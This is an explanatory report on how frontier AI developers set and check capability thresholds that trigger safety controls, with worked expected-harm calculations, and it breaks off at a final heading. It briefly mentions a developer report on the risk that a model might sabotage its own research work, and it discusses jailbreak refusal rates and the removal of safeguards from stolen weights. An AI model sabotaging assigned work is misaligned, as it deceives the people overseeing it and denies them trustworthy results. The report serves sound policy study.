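# Setting and Validating Quantitative Capability Levels for AI Safety Controls

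## What is a capability level, and how does it govern safety controls?

A capability level, also called a "capability threshold" or "Critical Capability Level", is a described or numbered degree of AI capability that calls for specified safety controls. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, publish these levels in safety frameworks, along with the controls they promise to apply at each one. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. More than a dozen developers had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. The levels cover a few severe harms, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks, and models that act against human intentions or automate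 AI research.

Anthropic published the numbers behind its May 2025 decision about its model Claude Opus 4. To find out whether the model could help someone obtain a biological weapon, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft an acquisition plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People without the model scored 25% on average and people with it scored 63%. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 2.53×, where uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources available. Anthropic's threat analysis had put significant additional risk at an uplift of 5× or more, and acceptable risk at 2.8× or less.

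The model's result of 2.53× was below the 2.8× threshold, but Anthropic still released it under stricter controls. Anthropic explained at the release that its policy requires these controls when a model reaches the capability level, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. A result of 2.53× was too close to the threshold to determine that. The result mattered a good deal to the decision but didn't settle it alone, because other tests also made the level harder to rule out. On one of two long virology exercises, the model scored 0.83, and any score above 0.80 counted towards the level.

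### Levels of models, controls and organisations

A control is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, restricting who may use it, or guarding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. A control level is a stated degree of strength that a control must have or has been shown to have. One example is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the package of controls that Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives its two aims as making models harder to use for catastrophic harm and keeping outsiders from obtaining the weights. Anthropic defines the strength by the kind of attacker the controls should stop. The older ASL-2 security measures are meant to stop opportunistic thieves, while ASL-3 should also hold against sophisticated attackers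 who don't work for a state.

Capability levels and safeguard levels are easy to confuse, partly because their labels have overlapped. In the Claude Opus 4 tests, Anthropic used "ASL-4 autonomy" for a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, but a model with that ability required the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic later made the names more distinct. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had "CB-1" capabilities (help with making known chemical or biological weapons) but not "CB-2" capabilities (help with novel ones), and applied ASL-3 protections.

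"Capability" can also refer to how well an organisation does its job. This report uses "process level" for that sense, meaning a rating of how well an organisation carries out a governance process, such as testing before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives similar ratings, scoring developers' frameworks in per cent on each criterion. One developer got 10% for defining thresholds on its risk indicators, because it described benchmarks but didn't specify what results would call for action. It got 0% for justifying departures from the risk tolerances of other industries. These scores cover only what a company has written down, whereas a full process level would also cover whether staff run the tests on time and whether a bad result stops a release.

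### From tolerable harm to a working safeguard

A capability level makes sense only as one step in a sequence that starts with harm and ends with people taking action. Each step can be quantified, though with a different kind of number.

1. Somebody sets a risk tolerance, the amount of expected harm or the probability of a given harm that they will accept. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, who cite both figures, found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind.
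2. From the tolerance, and from a picture of how the harm would come about, the developer derives a capability level: what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to exceed the tolerance if nobody guarded it. The level may be a sentence or a quantity such as an uplift of 5×.
3. An indicator shows where a given model stands. This is usually a number already, for instance a test score or the share of tasks completed.
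4. The level calls for a control of a certain strength. One could state that strength as the share of harmful requests that must fail, or as the hours of work that an expert should need to get past the safeguard.
5. The developer gathers evidence that the control works, by attacking it and counting how often the attack succeeds.
6. A process makes people act on all this. It settles who runs the tests, how often, and who may halt a release. Intervals and deadlines are numbers, and so are the ratings that outsiders give.

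*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls a measurable sign of the risk a "key risk indicator" and a measurable sign of the mitigation achieved a "key control indicator". A developer's risk tolerance and its threshold on the risk indicator together determine the minimum threshold that the control indicator has to meet. Let $R(c,k)$ be the risk from a model of capability $c$ behind controls of strength $k$, and let $T$ be the tolerance. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which $R(c,k) \le T$.

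As a hypothetical example, suppose the tolerance for a certain kind of attack is one in 10,000 a year, and an unguarded model would bring the risk to one in 1,000. If risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts blocked, the controls have to block nine attempts in ten. If the next model doubles the unguarded risk, they have to block nineteen in twenty. Under *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a developer that cannot build controls that strong must pause development until it can. The paper adds that few mitigations exist for the most severe risks, so in practice a developer mostly keeps within its tolerance by limiting what the model can do.

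OpenAI's decision about its model Astra uses numbers for some of these links and words for others. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. One of the two conditions for that level is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". What counts as "many" is a matter of judgement. The indicators were more exact. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. It also had experts work with Astra against a hardened browser and operating system.

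As evidence for the controls, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The process also led OpenAI to hold back a large training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. The announcement doesn't include a tolerance, or a refusal rate that OpenAI would have considered too low. The published figures therefore show that the controls improved, but readers can't use them to check OpenAI's judgement that the controls became good enough.

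### Compute, risk, capability and outcome thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four quantities, including capability, on which a developer or regulator can base a control.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure and to forecast before training begins. But it is a crude sign of danger, because better algorithms let smaller models do what once took large ones, and some large models are harmless. Koessler and her co-authors and the Forum would both use it only as a first filter, which is roughly its role in the EU's AI Act. (A newer proposal in the same spirit comes from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: he is OpenAI's chief scientist, and would have developers compare models by how well they predict text.)

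The risk threshold, at the other end, directly sets the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given size. It ties the decision more closely to what people care about than anything else does. But nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for AI, which, unlike aviation, has almost no record of past failures to work from. A company that must stay under a number also has a motive to produce low estimates.

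Capability thresholds sit between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and are the most common type in safety frameworks. Capabilities are easier to measure than risks and are a better indicator of danger than compute. But the same capability can do more or less harm depending on who gets access and what defences exist. Outcome thresholds are meant to address this. The developer starts from an intolerable result, such as a particular kind of attack, and assesses whether the model would uniquely enable it, as in Meta's framework of February 2025. The scenarios stay useful as models change, but whether a model uniquely enables an outcome depends on what others have released. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of "risk creep" when developers count only the risk that their own model adds, because many small additions, each acceptable alone, can amount to a large one.

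Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. That seems sensible while risk estimates are poor. But someone still has to write down the risk tolerance, because otherwise no one can check whether a capability level is too high or too low.

Frameworks also tend to apply two thresholds in sequence. Developers first assess whether the model could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it could, they then assess whether the model, with its safeguards on, is safe enough to deploy or train further. OpenAI judged that Astra met this second standard and said it planned to make the model available soon, so a model that reaches a capability level can still be released.

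### Validity and reliability

Any number in the chain can lack validity or reliability. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to capture. A written quiz on swimming strokes has poor validity as a test of whether someone can swim, because a child may get every answer right and still sink. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Kitchen scales that show 900 grams for a bag of flour and 1,100 grams a minute later are unreliable. The swimming quiz may well be perfectly reliable despite its poor validity, so consistent scores alone are little evidence that a test is valid.

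Anthropic ran into both problems with Claude Opus 4. It conceded that a written planning exercise is a weak proxy for a real attempt, in which people also need materials, persistence and skill that comes only from practice. Ho and Berg (2025) discussed the same decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and asked whether tests of this sort measure the real danger at all. Anthropic also said that one set of 33 questions about biological weapons had low scoring reliability because humans graded the answers.

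The uplift figure is given to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that. Anthropic gives both group averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that is a plausible range for each average, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3, which is comfortably acceptable, to about 6.3, which is past the 5× mark. This calculation is crude, and the true ratio is unlikely to lie at either extreme, but the uncertainty is a good reason to keep a safety margin between the result that prompts action and the level itself.

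The wording of a level can also leave room for disagreement. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reports the criticism that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. He contrasts this with British government guidance that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold.

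### The Seoul commitments

Most developers wrote their frameworks after signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. According to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

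The companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, monitor how close their models come to them, and describe the controls that would keep risk within them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must follow a process it has set out in advance, and in the extreme case it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also agreed to assign roles and sufficient resources to this process, and to tell the public how they are carrying out their commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

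The signatories accepted nearly the whole chain but kept wide discretion over its first links. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. No company has to state a number. The text sets some conditions: it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined, and the company should give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025. At the same Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, in a separate statement announced by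 the UK government.

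## Where do developers set their levels today, and how many are numbers?

The Seoul signatories were free to state their thresholds in words, and the leading developers have mostly done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have fourteen levels between them for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only two include a number that can be compared with a measurement, and both concern AI research.

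Other developers publish frameworks too. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Anterola, Ball and colleagues report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. They focus on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the main frontier companies, and so does the table below.

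Anthropic revises its policy most often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI is working on a replacement, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, but it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation.

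### The levels side by side

The right-hand column gives the baseline a company has written into the level, either what people could do or how fast research would go without the AI.

| Domain | Level | What the model can do | Number in the level? | Comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | No | Yes: tools available in 2021 |
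| | OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | No | No |
| | Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No | No |
| | Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Can substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons | Only as an illustration | In part: the best AI models of 2023 |
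| | Google DeepMind, tracked level | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | No | Yes: no generative AI |
| | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives the same actors uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No | Yes: no generative AI |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | No | No |
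| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | No | No |
| | Anthropic | No level | – | – |
| | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for additional expected harm at severe scale | No | Yes: no generative AI |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI, High | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | No | In part: researchers' 2024 baseline |
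| | OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or brings a generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | Yes | In part: the 2024 pace |
| | Anthropic | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5, or AI progress doubles in speed | Yes | Yes, for the doubling: progress without significant AI contributions |
| | Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Has helped to speed up AI progress substantially from historical rates | No | In part: historical rates |
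| | Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at approximately comparable cost | No | Yes: the human team |

A level for misuse has to specify who gets the help, what they could do with it, what they could have done without it, and how much difference the model must make. The companies define who gets the help fairly exactly at their lower biological levels. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. But the companies always describe the amount of difference in words, such as "meaningful", "significantly" or "severe scale", rather than numbers.

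Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose people score 20% on a planning task with no AI, 30% with the best model of 2023 and 60% with a new one. The uplift is 3× against no AI but only 2× against the older model. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it could miss a large increase made up of many small ones. Fixing the baseline at 2021 or at "no generative AI" prevents this.

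Even when a developer measures a capability level against a world without AI, it may still consider newer models when deciding which controls to apply. Google DeepMind may judge the remaining risk acceptable partly because other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, but promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

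The frameworks differ most on cyberattacks. Until February 2026, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a danger for which it had not yet settled a threshold. It then dropped the category, but it still runs the tests. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on the harm expected from it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's level. This might happen if the model could attack well-defended targets but defenders could use similar tools to repair their systems first. Neither of the other two companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical cyber level.

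The companies also disagree about which dangers need a level. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. Google DeepMind's weapons levels include nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI treats as a subject for further research and Anthropic leaves out of its weapons levels. A company can have fewer levels than another without having looser ones, so counting levels is a poor way to compare frameworks.

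### Numbers in levels, tests and safeguards

People may call a framework "quantitative" because it has a number in the level itself, in a test the developer uses to check the level, or in a measurement of how the model behaves with its safeguards on.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a number. One way to reach the level is to make a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The other way is to develop a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one. The numerical condition is therefore met only after months of much faster progress, which is rather late to start building controls. The condition that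 might give some warning depends on what "superhuman" means.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a level for models that could replace human AI researchers, but only Anthropic gives a number for cost. It requires costs within a factor of 5 of the human researchers', while Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable" costs. A model that did the work at four times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's, though the wording leaves room for argument.

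The numbers are in AI research because a developer can time its own research, but it can't wait for biological attacks and count them. Google DeepMind argues that tests for misuse have to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing dangerous help out of a model than its developer did in testing. But it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use its own record of progress as evidence there.

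OpenAI also puts numbers on severe harm. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses these figures to help decide which dangers deserve a level, but a tester can't compare a model's score with them directly. California and New York law set a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

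Numbers in tests are much more common. Examples are Anthropic's 2.8× and 5× uplifts for Claude Opus 4 and the score of 0.80 on a virology exercise. Anthropic used these numbers to interpret its results, and could have changed them without changing the sentence in its policy. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. The thresholds may draw on test results and expert opinion, and the framework gives no values for them. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. That is sensible if the test was too easy, but an outsider who sees only the new value cannot tell whether it was.

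Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreak requests measures its behaviour with safeguards on. A developer could turn such a figure into a commitment, for example that a model will answer at most one prohibited request in a hundred. This would be a useful control level but a poor measure of capability. A model that could really help a weapon-maker might answer one prohibited request in a hundred, while another that knows hardly any chemistry answers half of them. The first would have the better safeguard score, but it would be far more dangerous if thieves copied the weights of both and removed the safeguards.

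Anthropic sets a relative standard for safeguards instead of a rate. It promises to keep its classifier guards, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose. An outsider could check this if Anthropic tested the old and new filters against the same attacks and published both results.

### How a sentence becomes a verdict

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Each level is defined in one sentence, and much of the difference between them is in the footnotes. CB-1 is about people with basic training and existing weapons. CB-2 is about a well-resourced team that wants to develop a novel weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent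 PhDs from top programmes. "A small number" means something like hundreds, and "otherwise" means with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

These notes make the level much more exact. They also show that a trial like the one for Claude Opus 4 would be weak evidence about CB-2, because a model might raise beginners from 25% to 63% by explaining textbook material that the well-resourced team would already know. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a substitute. A model that can do four-fifths of a specialist's work arguably hasn't substituted for the specialist if the team remains stuck on the last fifth, but a team that could do the last fifth alone would no longer need the specialist.

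The controls for the two levels differ less than the level descriptions suggest. At CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones, applied to a wider set of uses, and it would advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry go further, with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably, but says it can't commit to those on its own.

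OpenAI assessed Astra against its Critical cyber level, which has two conditions. The first is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention.

ExploitBench and the newer test of 20 flaws used known flaws, so no score on them alone could have met this condition and put Astra at Critical. The exercise against a browser and an operating system came closer to testing the condition, but it covered only two hardened systems, and experts worked with the model.

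OpenAI had to settle the rest by judgement. In August 2026 it announced that its results, "in addition to expert assessments", had led it to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That is a weaker finding than showing that the model has them, and a company that acts on it will sometimes guard a model more heavily than necessary. This seems the right way to err when the harm could be so large. But OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, and a company can rarely rule anything out completely. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, so its line lies somewhere between Sol and Astra, but readers can't tell on which side a model halfway between the two would have fallen.

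The developers' own staff make these judgements. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

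### Why use words?

Anthropic gives the fullest defence of verbal levels. In October 2024, when it stopped fixing its tests in advance, it argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or may trigger action long before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each one beforehand was impractical. Anthropic's first policy included a numerical safety margin, a 6× buffer in scale between the current model and the level. Anthropic dropped this because the science of testing wasn't mature enough for it to predict how large the buffer should be.

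Another problem is that tests saturate. Once a model gets everything right, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger one. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 95% on ExploitBench, Astra would have qualified, but nobody could have told from the score whether it could break into a system whose flaws were still unknown. OpenAI would then have had to change the level or keep a meaningless one.

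Numerical levels can be unclear too. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its level for a doubling in the speed of AI progress because readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. It revised the wording again in July.

Critics complain that nobody outside the company can check a word like "significant". Anterola and colleagues argue that developers often rely on private tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a level. A company can then defend a fast release while claiming to keep much the same commitments as its competitors. Pistillo reported this objection to "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework. The wording of the current framework is only partly better. It still uses the word "meaningful", but it defines the novice and compares the model's help with the tools of 2021. Two observers would know what to compare,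 even if they disagreed about whether the difference was large enough.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both acknowledge that their assessments are partly subjective. Google DeepMind expects its assessments often to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out one of its AI research levels for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It didn't want to rely on them alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework had improved on the previous version but still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

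Anthropic would prefer that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. This would help with the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the wording more exact, and Anthropic warns that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. Anthropic's objections are strongest against test scores that stay in a framework for years. The critics mainly want to know how much help, or how much harm, is too much, and whether the developer decided this before it saw the results. A developer could keep a level defined in words and, before testing each model, publish the scores that would lead it to conclude that the model had or hadn't reached that level. It could replace tests once they saturated, as long as it explained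 each change. Readers could then check whether the developer had kept to its published scores, even if they disagreed with them.

Showing that the scores were the right ones would be harder. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' wording into common numbers. They found a single rate of progress that could cover all three companies' levels for AI research. They could make only very uncertain estimates for cyberattacks, and they found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. Any figure that a developer wrote into its biological level today would therefore be largely a guess, and outsiders could check only whether the developer had stuck to it.

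## How can a level be derived from the harm that is tolerable?

A developer can decide how much harm it would accept, work out what a model would have to be able to do to cause more than that, and set the level there rather than guess. Koessler and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024. Researchers have since tried the calculation in some detail for cyberattacks and have partly completed it for biological weapons.

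### Setting the tolerance first

To derive a level from a risk tolerance, the company builds risk models, which trace the pathways from a capability to deaths or economic damage. It uses them to identify the capability at which the risk from an AI model without safeguards would exceed the tolerance. Once the company has set the level, it bases its decisions mainly on that level.

Koessler and colleagues want the tolerance to inform the level but not determine it. If the estimates suggest that a level is too lax, a company could still keep it because the capability is very beneficial, or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimates. That's fair while the estimates are so poor, but it leaves a large loophole, since a company that dislikes an estimate can usually find reasons to distrust it.

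They start with harm mainly because the levels are supposed to limit harm to other people, and a capability is only a stand-in for that harm. Measuring cyber and biological risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, also lets a company set both levels at the same risk. If it writes each level separately, it may accept a hundred times more risk in one area than in the other without anyone having chosen to. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

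Deriving a level from tolerable harm can also make it less strict. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely this was. Levels set that way may be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the tolerance. It depends on value judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin, and the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. Regulators also have intelligence about malicious groups, which companies lack, though companies know more about their models. But Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to wait for regulators, because companies already accept some level of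 risk each time they release a model, whether or not they write it down.

Other industries offer only loose guidance on how much risk is tolerable. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference that depends on the industry and country.

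The scope of a tolerance matters as much as the number. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A developer that split one danger into ten and kept the same limit for each would be accepting ten times the risk. The period matters too, because twelve months would suit a company's planning but leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues also want the tolerance to limit the absolute increase in harm, since the same percentage rise means far more extra deaths from heart attacks than from sharks.

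### From attacks to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to compare the companies' misuse levels. (For automated AI research, they use the speed of progress instead.) Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, had already set out much of the structure. It starts by listing attack pathways, such as phishing or ransomware against large companies. For each pathway $j$, the expected harm in a year is

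$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

where $N_j$ is the number of attempts, $P_j$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the average harm from a success. The analyst calculates this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and takes the difference. Adding up the differences for all pathways gives the harm that AI adds. The last step is to multiply by a number $s_r$ for the way the developer releases the model:

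$$\Delta H_r = s_r \sum_j \left( N_j^{AI} P_j^{AI} h_j^{AI} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

Here $s_r$ is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public API, and lower if the developer restricts access. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

An invented example shows how to derive a level this way. Suppose criminals without AI attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of harm per success. That gives 200 successes and $100 million of harm a year. With a new model, they make 12,000 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, which gives 360 successes and $180 million of harm. The model has added $80 million of harm a year.

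Suppose the tolerance is $50 million of added harm. Total harm may then be at most $150 million, or 300 successes. With 12,000 attempts, the success rate must stay at or below 2.5%. The developer could also keep the model as it is and restrict access. An $s_r$ of 0.625 would reduce the added harm from $80 million to $50 million. The tolerance therefore limits the combination of capability and access, so a developer can allow more of one by reducing the other.

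To turn the 2.5% into a capability level, someone has to connect it to a test score, because nobody can measure how often criminals would succeed with a model they haven't used. Suppose experts look at a test with five tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate that criminals would succeed 2.4% of the time with a model that can do the first three tasks, and 2.8% of the time with one that can also do the fourth. The developer would then set the level at the fourth task, or perhaps at the third if it wanted a safety margin.

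The answer is sensitive to the other inputs. If AI leads criminals to make 15,000 attempts instead of 12,000, then 300 successes is a rate of 2%, the same as without AI, so any increase in the success rate would exceed the tolerance. If the number of attempts stays at 10,000, the rate can rise to 3%. Two analysts who agree on the tolerance and on the meaning of every test score could therefore still set quite different levels if they expect different numbers of attempts.

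### What the model gives for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. They then estimate what Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add if anyone could use it through a public API.

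The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. It also assumes that AI adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year. The same calculation across all ten pathways gives $67.9 billion a year.

Apart from the $500 billion, nearly all of these inputs are the paper's own illustrative estimates. Anterola and colleagues chose the attempts, success rates and harms for the ten pathways to add up to the total, so the split between pathways isn't a finding. They warn against using the numbers for release decisions without independent validation.

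The $67.9 billion includes only the harm from extra attempts. The calculation keeps the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts at 10%, as if the criminals behind them never used the model. If those criminals also succeeded 12% of the time, and attackers on the other five pathways below the most sophisticated ones improved in the same way, the same inputs would give about $164 billion. In the invented example above, counting only the 2,000 extra attempts would give $30 million instead of $80 million.

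The calculation also errs in the other direction because it leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI, which they can use to find and repair flaws or filter phishing emails. About 73% of the total comes from low-skill crime, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. Even if defenders offset all of that, $18.25 billion would remain.

The table shows how far the estimate of Anterola and colleagues moves when one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

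| What changes | Lower case | Upper case | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's success at a simulated network attack | 0 in 10 runs | 6 in 10 runs | $49.9 billion to $67.9 billion |
| Share of added low-skill crime that defensive AI cancels | 75% | None | $30.7 billion to $67.9 billion |
| Cost of cybercrime without AI | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
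| Release | Vetted customers only | Open weights | $0.32 billion to $135.8 billion |

How the developer releases the model makes by far the largest difference, a factor of more than 400. The model's capability makes the smallest difference because Anterola and colleagues hold the boost to phishing and other low-skill crime constant while they vary the model's success in the simulation. A model that never completes the simulated attack still adds almost $50 billion.

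This makes it awkward to derive a capability level from these numbers. As a reference point, Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year, which they take from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that California's figure is for a single incident, whereas theirs is a total for many small crimes. At the assumed cost of cybercrime, a model would exceed $1 billion by raising cybercrime by more than 0.2%. With that tolerance and these inputs, the level would be below every model in their comparison, including those that failed every run.

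To stay under $1 billion with a model like Mythos Preview, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The estimate of $0.32 billion for vetted customers meets that target, but it depends on values of $s_r$ that are assumed and that nobody has measured. They range from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

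### The proposed cyber floor

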